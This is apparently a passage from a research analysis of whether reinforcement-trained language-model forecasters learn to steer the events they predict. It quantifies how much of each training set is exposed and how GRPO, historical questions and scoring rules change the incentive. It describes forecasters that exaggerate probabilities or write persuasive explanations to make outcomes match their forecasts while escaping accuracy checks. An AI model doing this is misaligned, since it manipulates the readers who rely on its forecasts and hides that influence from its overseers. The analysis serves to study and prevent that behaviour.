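The largest losses in accuracy come from a study of academic judgement rather than world events. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) took four models trained on management research and tested them in seven other fields. Their accuracy was 55% to 59% in management and averaged 32% to 38% in the other fields, a drop of 17 to 27 percentage points.

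A model can also know a subject well and still forecast it poorly. In the study by Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right scientific approach from four options 79% of the time, but correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

A model may also learn very little from some insulated questions. If nobody can predict a month's rainfall much better than chance, a model trained on rainfall questions can learn not to be overconfident, but not much else.

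Accuracy can differ widely between topics even in models without special training. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that GPT-5, without access to news, was right on 84% of geopolitical questions but 52% of sports questions. Each topic had only 25 questions, and a model can get most geopolitical questions right by expecting nothing dramatic to happen.

These studies suggest that training a model only on insulated questions would teach it some general skills, such as stating its confidence accurately, but would probably leave it weaker at forecasting politics. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same number of questions, one only on insulated questions and the other on a mix of insulated and other questions, then comparing their unpublished forecasts of the same political events.

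Developers may be able to avoid much of this drawback by training on historical questions about politics, such as last year's tariff disputes, and restricting only the live questions to topics that a forecast is unlikely to influence.

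## What share of AI forecasters' training questions could be influenced?

The amount of training material a developer would lose by avoiding exposed topics depends on which questions AI forecasters train on. Most of these questions are historical, so a new forecast can't affect their outcomes. But a developer who switched to live questions would probably use similar ones, so the useful measure is the share that a published forecast could have influenced while the questions were still open.

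### What the training sets contain

The Polymarket set that Afifi and colleagues released in October 2026 has the clearest breakdown by subject. Of its 2,113 training questions, 40% concern politics, 34% concern cryptocurrency or finance, and the remaining 26% cover weather, AI and technology, and other subjects.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, then added 100,000 that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. The questions they quote vary widely in how much a published forecast could influence the outcome. One asks whether London's highest temperature on a certain day will be 37–38°F, and another whether Apple will launch an iPhone SE on February 19. A third asks whether Donald Trump will say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel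 Macron. One version of the model gave this a probability of exactly zero, though Trump could have made that forecast wrong by repeating the word for less than a minute.

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Scott Jeen and colleagues describe about 10,000 generated questions, all about whether an event will happen before a certain date. Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label* also used generated questions. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet on 1,028 events from a larger Polymarket collection, which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecast-Dojo*. The largest set of open-ended questions is OpenForesight, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. A language model wrote the OpenForesight questions from articles in Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times.

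| Training set | Questions | Source | Time from forecast to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Polymarket | 7–90 days |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 + 100,000 | Polymarket + generated | Polymarket: from a random date while the market was open |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | Generated | Not stated |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | Generated from news | Days to several weeks |
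| AlphaBet | 1,028 events | Polymarket | At least 2 days |
| OpenForesight | 52,183 + 2,000 | Generated from news + Metaculus | Newest article is at least a month older than the resolution |

Comparable percentages by subject don't seem to be available for the other sets, though *Future-as-Label* lists politics, economics and corporate actions among its subjects. Several of the datasets are public, including OpenForesight and the Forecast-Dojo collection, so researchers could count the questions on each subject.

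The source of the questions gives a rough idea of the mix. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* cites earlier work that found too many questions about US politics on all the main forecasting platforms. Polymarket also leans towards cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus towards technology and Kalshi towards sports. Manifold has many questions about its users' personal lives. These are probably among the easiest for a forecast to influence, because the person who decides the answer often reads the odds on the site.

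At least one training set may have included questions whose outcomes were still open when the model answered them. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that its 680 questions for reinforcement learning were created before training and resolved afterwards. Nothing suggests, however, that anyone published the model's answers.

### How to count exposed questions

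Nobody seems to have published a count of the training questions that a forecast could influence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future work. Lee and colleagues name self-fulfilling predictions as a challenge but don't appear to estimate how many questions such predictions affect.

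Anyone making such a count would first have to decide how visible the forecast is. A reasonable assumption is that it is as visible as Polymarket's own price.

Raters would then need a codebook, meaning written rules for scoring each question. They could start by setting aside questions that pass one of the three tests of insulation in the previous section, and score the rest like this:

| Factor | Low (0.1) | High (0.5) |
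|---|---|---|
| Audience reach | Few of the people who matter would see and believe the forecast | Many of them, or the main decider, would |
| Lead time | Readers could make only a small part of their full response | Readers could make most of it |
| Outcome elasticity | Readers' actions would barely change the probability | Readers' actions could change it a lot |

Multiplying the three scores gives a rough exposure score. A question about whether a chief executive will say a certain word scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A Senate race might score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, because most voters won't change their behaviour. Only the chief executive question counts as exposed if the threshold is 0.05, but both count if it is 0.02. Since elections may be a large part of the politics category, the choice of threshold could change the result more than any disagreement between raters.

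Raters should score elasticity regardless of whether the influence is positive or negative, and record the direction separately. They should also note whether someone could easily tamper with the resolution source. For example, someone might tamper with the thermometer used to resolve a weather question, even if a forecast couldn't affect the weather itself.

Two people would score the same random sample without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they rate 200 questions, each marks 40 as exposed, and they agree on 170. That is 85% agreement, which sounds good, but two people who each marked a random 20% would agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

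κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these raters agree only moderately. Both marked the same 25 questions as exposed, and at least one of them marked 55. The exposed share of this sample is best reported as a range from 12.5% to 27.5%, because an average of 20% would hide the disagreement.

A language model could rate the other 1,913 questions in the Polymarket set, once researchers had tested it on human-rated questions they hadn't used to write its instructions. Models already do simpler checks in these projects. The two models that graded answers for OpenForesight agreed about 97% of the time and were right in at least 95% of manually checked cases. Afifi and colleagues tested whether five models could spot pages that would reveal an outcome, and one, Claude Haiku, made no mistakes on the labelled cases.

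Even a good model rater can bias the estimated share of exposed questions. Suppose it flags 90% of exposed questions and 10% of the others. If it flags 30% of all questions, the true share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. They can't look up a question's exposure the way they could look up a prime minister's name to check a model's answer. If two raters both overestimate how much politicians care about betting odds, they will agree and both be wrong. Publishing a random half of a set of forecasts, as in the experiment described in the previous section, would be a better test of the ratings.

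### A range for the 2,113 questions

Until someone does this work, we can only estimate the share from assumptions. The percentages in the third column below are guesses, not measurements.

| Subject | Questions | Assumed share exposed | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 845 | 10–60% | 85–507 |
| Crypto and finance | 718 | 5–50% | 36–359 |
| The rest | 550 | 5–30% | 27–165 |
| Total | 2,113 | 7–49% | 148–1,031 |

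The low figure for politics counts mainly decisions by one person whose reasons are nearly balanced. The high figure also counts many votes, negotiations and elections in which people who can affect the result read the odds. For finance, the high figure assumes that a published forecast can noticeably shift many prices, and the low figure assumes that it can do so only for small assets and company announcements. The remaining questions include those about weather, which a forecast mostly can't influence, and those about AI and technology, where companies can often choose a release date.

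Politics accounts for 20 of the 42 percentage points between the low and high totals, compared with 15 for finance and 7 for the rest. Researchers who can rate only one subject should therefore choose politics. If they found that 25–35% of the political questions were exposed, the range for the whole set would narrow to 13–39%.

The finance share is probably closer to 5% than to 50%, because these questions resolve at least a week after the forecast and many probably concern large assets such as Bitcoin, whose prices are hard to move for that long. If we assume 5–15% for finance and use the narrower range for politics, the total is 13–27%.

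Rating more questions would reduce random error but not disagreement about what counts as exposed. If 30% of a random sample of 200 political questions are exposed, the margin of error is about six points either way for politics, or two to three points for the whole set. Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 could easily change the estimate by more than that.

### How filters change the mix

Developers don't use every question they find, and the questions they discard may be more or less exposed to influence than those they keep. Afifi and colleagues required at least $5,000 in trading. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues kept only markets with enough trading on most days and enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) was the most selective, using for training the 512 unresolved Polymarket questions with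 the highest trading volume, with the current market price in place of the outcome.

These filters select widely watched events, so the people who can affect the outcome are more likely to have seen the odds. But the filters don't necessarily raise exposure, because the biggest markets often concern events such as presidential elections, in which each reader has little influence, and one forecaster has a harder time moving prices in those markets. A $5,000 minimum is also low. The contract on whether Karoline Leavitt would say "NATO" at a briefing attracted about $10,000, so it would qualify.

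Keeping only undecided questions probably has a clearer effect, raising the share whose outcomes a small push might change. Afifi and colleagues kept questions with a market price between 10 and 90 cents on the forecast date. The Forecast-Dojo filters likewise remove events whose market price already implies a nearly certain outcome. By the normal-curve reasoning used earlier for share prices, a push one tenth as large as the typical random variation in an outcome adds about 4 percentage points to a probability of 50%, but only 1.9 points to a probability of 10% and 0.5 points to one of 2%.

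In a hypothetical example, 300 of 1,000 markets are exposed, and the filter keeps 60% of these but only 30% of the others. The new set has 180 exposed questions and 210 others, so the exposed share rises from 30% to 46%.

But a price near 50 cents can also mean that traders don't know something already settled, such as last month's inflation rate. To tell the two cases apart, raters have to look at the question as well as its price.

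Minimum horizons remove some exposed questions but give readers of the remaining forecasts more time to act. Afifi and colleagues placed every forecast at least seven days before resolution, which excludes five-minute Bitcoin contracts and any market that opened only a few days before the speech it covered. A week is also long enough for a minister to read a forecast and decide whether to resign.

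The form of a question also affects whether a forecast could influence its answer. OpenForesight's filters removed questions with numerical answers, which cut the set from 150,500 to 62,279. Many questions about outcomes that depend on millions of people, such as inflation and unemployment, have numerical answers. The remaining answers are mostly names and places. One remaining question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025, which depends on a few hundred politicians. The filter therefore probably raised the exposed share, although some questions answered with a name are also hard to influence, such as who will win a tennis match. Questions with deadlines in Thinking Machines' set may also be unusually exposed when one person controls the timing, because moving a decision by a few days can change the answer.

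### Why some questions count for more in training

In Turtel and colleagues' larger experiment, market questions made up only 9% of the total, and the rest were generated. If 30% of the market questions and 10% of the generated ones were exposed, about 12% of the whole set would be exposed. Even an exact count would not show how much the exposed questions affect the model.

AlphaBet's 1,028 events became 3,965 training tasks because the model forecast the same event on different dates. The number of dates per event grows with the square root of the number of days available, from a minimum of three to a maximum of ten. An event with 100 available days gets ten forecasts, while one with nine days gets three. If long-running political disputes are more exposed than short-lived events, counting each event once understates the exposed share of training tasks.

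Most of these projects use versions of an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the reward for each of a model's attempts at a question with the average for that question and makes the better attempts more likely. If all the attempts get the same reward, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose two events don't happen, and the model makes four attempts at forecasting each. With the reward 1 − p², the results are:

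| Forecasts | Rewards | Average distance from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, 10%, 10%, 12% | 0.994, 0.990, 0.990, 0.986 | 0.002 |
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.96, 0.84, 0.64, 0.36 | 0.20 |

Each question counts once in the dataset, but the second produces almost a hundred times as much signal. Thinking Machines point out that exact ties are extremely unlikely with this kind of reward, since even slightly different probabilities earn different scores. A question on which the attempts nearly agree therefore still teaches the model something, but very little.

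This depends on the version of the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides the differences by their standard deviation within the group, which would give the two questions above about the same weight. Turtel and colleagues found that this division encouraged extreme forecasts. With it, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division made AlphaBet's probabilities less accurate but barely affected how often its top choice was right. Both groups therefore preferred to omit the division, as did Thinking Machines. In their training, a question counts for more when the model's attempts at it differ more.

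The choice of reward also affects how much a model learns from hard questions. When OpenForesight's developers rewarded the model only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of test questions. If every attempt at a training question ends that way, each earns roughly zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When the developers added a reward for correct answers, the model started to guess on hard questions and could learn from the results, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

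Exposed questions may account for a disproportionate share of the training signal, because outcomes that people can still change are often hard to predict, and the model's attempts at them may disagree more. If exposed questions produce twice as much signal as others on average, their 7–49% share of the Polymarket set becomes 13–66% of the training signal. If they produce half as much, it becomes 4–32%. A developer could measure the actual share from the rewards recorded during training, by adding up how far each attempt's reward was from the group average for each question.

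## How does the mix of training questions affect a learned incentive to steer outcomes?

The share of exposed questions in a training set matters only if a model can earn more reward by influencing outcomes. It can do so on live questions with published forecasts, but not on historical questions. The extra reward is usually small, and a common training method cancels most of it.

### The reward for moving an outcome

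With the first section's reward, 1 − (p − y)², and a response function φ(p), the expected reward for publishing p is

1 − φ(p)(1 − p)² − (1 − φ(p))p²

As p rises, this changes at a rate of

2(φ(p) − p) + φ′(p)(2p − 1)

where φ′(p), the slope of the response function, is the exposure. The first term rewards accuracy, since it pushes the forecast towards the true probability. The second term rewards steering. When exposure is positive, it pushes forecasts above 50% up and forecasts below 50% down, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to score well on. It vanishes if exposure is zero or the forecast is exactly 50%.

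In the straight-line model, φ(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, publishing q is accurate but usually doesn't earn the most. For exposures below 0.5, the best report is

[2(1 − α)q − α] / [2(1 − 2α)]

with 0 or 1 replacing any result outside that range. Chan derives the same formula with an extra term for fines. The table shows what it implies when q = 0.7.

| Exposure (α) | Best report | True probability after publication | Extra expected reward over publishing 0.7 |
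|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.671 | 0.706 | 0.0011 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.0090 |

At an exposure of 0.3 and a q of 0.7, the forecaster reports 85%, exaggerating by 15 points. This raises the true probability by 4.5 points, to 74.5%. If q is above about 0.79, the best report is 100%.

Negative exposure leads to understated warnings. For example, if a forecaster publishes a 67% chance of an epidemic instead of 70%, slightly fewer people take precautions, which makes the epidemic slightly more likely and easier to predict.

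The incentive also depends on how uncertain the event is. At an exposure of 0.1, the extra reward is 0.002 when q is 0.9, but only 0.00003 when q is 0.55. Filtering for undecided questions therefore reduces the reward for steering each one, even if it raises the share of exposed questions.

### Average exposure and recognised exposure

Suppose 20% of a model's training questions have an exposure of 0.1, the rest have none, and the model can't tell them apart. The model then has the same incentive as if every question had an exposure of 0.02, and its best report when q = 0.7 is 0.704. The next table gives the best report for other mixes, assuming all the questions are live and the developer publishes every forecast. The 7% and 49% rows use the low and high estimates for the Polymarket set.

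| Share of questions exposed | Exposure 0.1 | Exposure 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.701 | 0.704 |
| 20% | 0.704 | 0.714 |
| 49% | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| 100% | 0.725 | 0.850 |

Adding insulated questions works well for a model like this. Questions with opposite exposures also offset each other. If another 10% of the questions had an exposure of −0.2, the average would be zero and the model would have no incentive to exaggerate in either direction.

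But a language model can probably tell from the question that a chief executive chooses her own words and that nobody chooses the date of an earthquake. If it recognises exposed questions, it has the full incentive to steer the outcome on each of them, so its best report at an exposure of 0.3 is 0.85 whether such questions make up 2% of the training set or half of it.

In that case, the mix affects only how many examples the model can learn from. A set of 10,000 questions with 20% exposed and a set of 100,000 with 2% exposed both contain 2,000 exposed questions. Adding insulated questions lowers the average exposure but leaves the model just as many opportunities to learn steering, so removing exposed questions is safer than diluting them.

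Real models are probably in between. If a model gives a question equal chances of having an exposure of 0.3 or 0, it should treat the exposure as 0.15 and report 0.743.

### Historical and live questions

These incentives exist only if the forecast can still affect the outcome. The outcome of a historical question is already settled, so a training set made entirely of such questions would not reward steering.

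Most of the training runs in the previous section used questions that had already been resolved. Afifi and colleagues trained their model on resolved questions. Ye and colleagues did the same, and also used resolved questions to choose among saved versions of their model. So neither project rewarded its model for changing an outcome.

Historical questions also weaken the incentive from live ones, at least for a model that can't tell the two apart. If 1,000 of 10,000 questions are live and 20% of those have an exposure of 0.1, average exposure is 0.002 and the best report is 0.7004. But a model might notice the difference, for example because its search results stop at an old cutoff date.

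Even live training doesn't always reward steering. A simple program could publish a forecast, wait for the outcome, and then move the forecast slightly towards 1 if the event happened or towards 0 if it didn't. On average, these adjustments follow only the accuracy term, because the program treats the outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated adjustments like this lead to a fixed point under suitable conditions. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast, rather than the score at each point, determines which one the program reaches.

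Reinforcement learning makes higher forecasts more likely if they scored better, even if they did so partly because they changed the outcomes. Outcome-based reinforcement learning on live questions is therefore the main concern.

### Several attempts, one published forecast

GRPO, the usual algorithm, greatly weakens the incentive because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the developer publishes only one attempt, that attempt may change the outcome, but GRPO training scores every attempt in the group against that same outcome.

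Suppose a question has q = 0.7 and an exposure of 0.3, and four attempts at it give forecasts of 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. Publishing 60% makes the true probability 67%, and publishing 80% makes it 73%. The table shows the expected rewards, with the difference from the group's average in brackets.

| Attempt | If the developer publishes 60% | If the developer publishes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.774 (+0.001) | 0.786 (−0.011) |
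| 70% (both attempts) | 0.778 (+0.005) | 0.802 (+0.005) |
| 80% | 0.762 (−0.011) | 0.798 (+0.001) |

The published attempt earns a reward of 0.798 if it forecasts 80% and 0.774 if it forecasts 60%, but publishing 80% also raises the other attempts' rewards. Relative to the group, both published forecasts score +0.001, and the honest 70% forecast scores highest in both cases. If the response function is linear and the developer picks the published attempt at random, the steering rewards cancel out on average, so the model has no incentive to shift all its forecasts up or down.

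Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average doesn't change the expected direction of training when the attempts have no effect on the outcome. Publishing an attempt breaks that condition. This helps here, because the subtraction then removes the reward for steering the outcome.

This protection fails if each attempt goes to different readers and gets its own outcome, as might happen if a company showed different forecasts to people in different cities. It also fails if the developer compares forecasts across questions or dates instead of within a group.

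*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses the same principle deliberately. Two or more forecasters predict the outcome of each action a decision-maker could take, and each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster doesn't improve its score by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because its rivals find that action easier to predict too. Hudson proves that in this setting only zero-sum scores can give the right incentives without favouring particular outcomes, and concludes that the right incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident. GRPO's comparison with the group average is also zero-sum, although Hudson's theorem doesn't cover GRPO.

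Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. With ordinary training, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first, then became much worse. They had learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the quality of its choices stopped improving. Zero-sum training avoided this.

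In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training that ignored their influence on decisions, as training on historical questions does, reduced the steering. Zero-sum competition between two different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and further. These results are encouraging, but they relied on a training program that could calculate exactly how each prediction changed the decision. No developer can calculate this for real readers.

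### Incentives that stay hidden until the method changes

A model can also start to steer because developers change how they select it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and a small change to the training method can reveal it.

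One test asks a program to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero on the next step and therefore easy to predict. Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusted each prediction only to reduce the current error.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Programs trained in large populations often failed the test. A copy that made its later tasks easier scored better on them, so it was less likely to be replaced, even though the measure of accuracy had not changed.

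A forecasting company could publish forecasts from several versions of a model and keep the version with the best live score. Each version might have learned only from historical questions, but this selection would still favour one whose forecasts happened to influence outcomes in the predicted direction. Training only on historical questions is therefore not enough to make the method safe, because the way the developer chooses the final version also matters.

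Such selection would usually have a weak effect. Suppose q is 0.7 for every question, 20% of the questions have an exposure of 0.3, and one version publishes 0.85 on those while the other always publishes 0.7. The steering version's average reward is 0.0018 higher, and each version would need about 100,000 live questions for that difference to be twice its standard error. With fewer questions, which version survives would depend mostly on luck.

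Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate environments so that no copy would benefit from making its environment easier. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommendation service. They also found a failure without population-based training, in a game where a program was supposed to consider only its immediate reward. In three of five runs, a standard learning method called Q-learning kept choosing the action that led to more reward later. Considering only immediate rewards therefore does not guarantee that an incentive will stay hidden.

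### Could a model steer without any reward for it?

Hudson lists another route to steering that doesn't need live training. A model trained only on historical questions might behave differently once it knows that its forecasts can affect outcomes.

A model trained on forecasting questions could learn to aim for either the most accurate probability or the best possible score. On historical questions, both aims lead to the same forecasts, so training on them can't favour one over the other. On live questions, the forecasts can differ, because a model aiming for the best score has an incentive to exaggerate if its forecast could influence the outcome. Historical questions could also teach a model how people react to forecasts, which it would need to learn to steer outcomes.

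A model trained on historical questions could still try to steer outcomes, but it would need more than knowledge to do so. It would have to pursue its score as a goal outside training, work out that readers will respond to its forecast, and choose the forecast accordingly. A model that has only learned to turn evidence into probabilities does none of this. Training on historical questions doesn't reward these extra steps, but it doesn't penalize them either if they never change an answer.

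In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a suitable training process can make dangerous steering very unlikely. They call the process consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it depends on what happens after anyone uses the predictions. The model learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may choose among saved versions only by their results on that dataset. Later events can enter a future model's dataset, but they can't reward the current model. Bengio and colleagues agree that choosing versions by the errors they make after release would create pressure to steer the world.

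Such a model could still predict the effects of its own forecasts. It would treat publishing each possible forecast as an action and estimate what would follow. A separate program with openly stated rules would then decide which forecast to publish. In the bank-run example from the first section, forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so the program could choose 10% because it is better for depositors. That choice would still influence the outcome, but people could inspect the reason for it.

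They answer the worry about hidden goals with a mathematical argument that, among models that fit the data about equally well, very few would make the coordinated errors needed to cause serious harm. The chance that training produces a dangerous model is at most the largest share of dangerous models at any level of fit, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million.

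Those two numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument for a small share is plausible for a plan that needs hundreds of consistent lies. It applies much less to a forecaster that exaggerates by a few points on some political questions, because that takes only one simple habit. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. For ordinary forecasting, the ban on feedback from live results is the more useful part of their proposal, because it removes the direct reward for exaggerations of any size.

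### Is the effect too small and noisy to learn?

Nobody seems to have made this objection in detail, but Lee and colleagues describe the difficulty behind it. The outcomes of real events depend partly on luck, and similar events are rare, so a model gets little clear information from each one.

As a rough calculation, suppose a forecaster publishes 65% on half of a set of exposed questions and 75% on the other half, with q = 0.7 throughout. At an exposure of 0.1, the average reward is only 0.004 higher for the 75% forecasts, while chance typically shifts the reward on a single question by about 0.2. Each half would need about 18,000 questions for the difference to be twice its standard error. At an exposure of 0.3, about 2,000 per half would be enough.

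For a model that recognises exposed questions, the mix matters most here because it determines how many live questions are needed. Two groups of 2,000 exposed questions each, or 4,000 in total, would require 20,000 live questions if 20% are exposed and 200,000 if 2% are. Afifi and colleagues trained on only 2,113 questions in total, but a service that forecast 200 live questions a day would collect 20,000 in 100 days.

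Noise alone doesn't prevent learning, since models do become more accurate by training on the same uncertain outcomes. But improving accuracy usually earns a much larger reward than steering. On an insulated question, correcting a forecast that is 20 points off adds 0.04 to the expected reward, 80 times as much as steering adds at an exposure of 0.1 and q = 0.7. A model would probably learn to correct its larger errors long before it learned to exaggerate slightly. The incentive to steer would matter more for a model that is already very accurate, because it would have fewer errors left to correct.

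The calculation also assumes that the model can influence events only through the number it publishes. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained also submits a written explanation with each probability. Suppose a persuasive explanation could raise an event's true probability from 70% to 80%, and the model published 80%. Its expected reward would rise from 0.79 to 0.84, a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.0005. The forecast would also be accurate, so checking it against outcomes would not reveal the influence.

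Comparing attempts within a group also weakens the incentive to write a persuasive explanation. If the other attempts reported 70%, their expected reward would rise to 0.83, and the persuasive attempt would have an advantage of only 0.01. That is still 20 times the gain from exaggerating the probability. A developer who trains on live questions could remove this incentive by publishing the probability without the explanation, but readers would then have less reason to trust it.

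The objection seems right for a forecaster that publishes only numbers and trains on a few thousand questions, but it is much weaker for a system that trains continuously on live questions and publishes its reasoning.

### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

Under the Brier score, the best-scoring report can never miss the true probability by more than half the exposure, which is five percentage points at an exposure of 0.1. Unless that report is 0% or 100%, the error equals the exposure times the report's distance from 50%. In the earlier example, this is 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version of the limit.

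They also show that for yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can make the error as small as the developer likes if exposure has a known maximum. One example is a rule whose penalty for a small mistake grows in proportion to e^(Kp), where the developer chooses K. The error is then the exposure divided by K, so keeping it to one percentage point or less at an exposure of 0.3 requires K to be at least 30.

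The drawback is that the rule penalises some mistakes far more than others. With K = 30, it penalises a small mistake near 67% about 150 times as heavily as one near 50%, so a model trained with it might hardly learn to forecast questions with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has this problem, and that the problem gets exponentially worse as the developer demands smaller errors.

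A repaired rule can also favour one accurate forecast over another. In the bank-run example, the Brier score gives the same expected result at 10% and 90%, but the exponential rule rewards the 90% forecast more. A developer who used the exponential rule to make forecasts more honest could give the model a reason to prefer a bank run. Reversing the rule would favour 10%, but to choose the right version for every question, the developer would already have to know which outcome was better.

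For questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as which of three companies will have the best AI model, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to exposure when exposure is low. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors were often substantial.

Chan considers fining forecasters for misreporting. If the expected fine is (p − q)², the best report at an exposure of 0.3 falls from 0.85 to about 0.74. Larger fines bring it closer to 0.70 but never all the way. A developer could subtract a similar penalty from a model's reward, but calculating it requires knowing q, which would make the forecast unnecessary.

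Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding a forecast only for how closely it matches the probability that results from publishing it, which removes the benefit of making an event more predictable. For a yes-or-no event, a developer could do this with two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that followed the same published forecast p. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an expected value of (p − φ(p))², where φ(p) is the probability of the event after p is published. This is zero whenever the forecast equals the probability it produces, whether that is near 50% or near certainty. The method could work where the same forecast applies to many similar cases, such as a school district's pupils, but not for a question that comes up only once.

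For most forecasting questions, changing the training method is more practical than changing how forecasts are scored. A developer can train and select models on historical questions, or compare several attempts at the same live question, all scored against the same outcome.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a trained language-model forecaster steers outcomes. Hudson used small networks in an artificial environment, Krueger and colleagues used even simpler learners, and the other results in this section are mathematical.

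Researchers could run a first test without influencing any real event. They would write fictional questions, choose the exposure, and have a program draw each outcome with probability φ(p). Some questions would describe people who could react to the forecast, and others events that nobody could change. The researchers would then train several copies of a model on sets in which 5%, 20% or 50% of the questions were exposed, and another copy on the same questions with outcomes fixed in advance.

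If the first copies exaggerated only on exposed questions, they would have learned to recognise exposure, whereas slight exaggeration on all questions would mean they were responding to the average incentive. Researchers could tell the copy with fixed outcomes that people would read its forecasts, to test whether a model starts to steer without any reward for it. They could then repeat the training with and without the comparison between attempts, to check whether the comparison cancels the incentive in practice as it does in the calculation.
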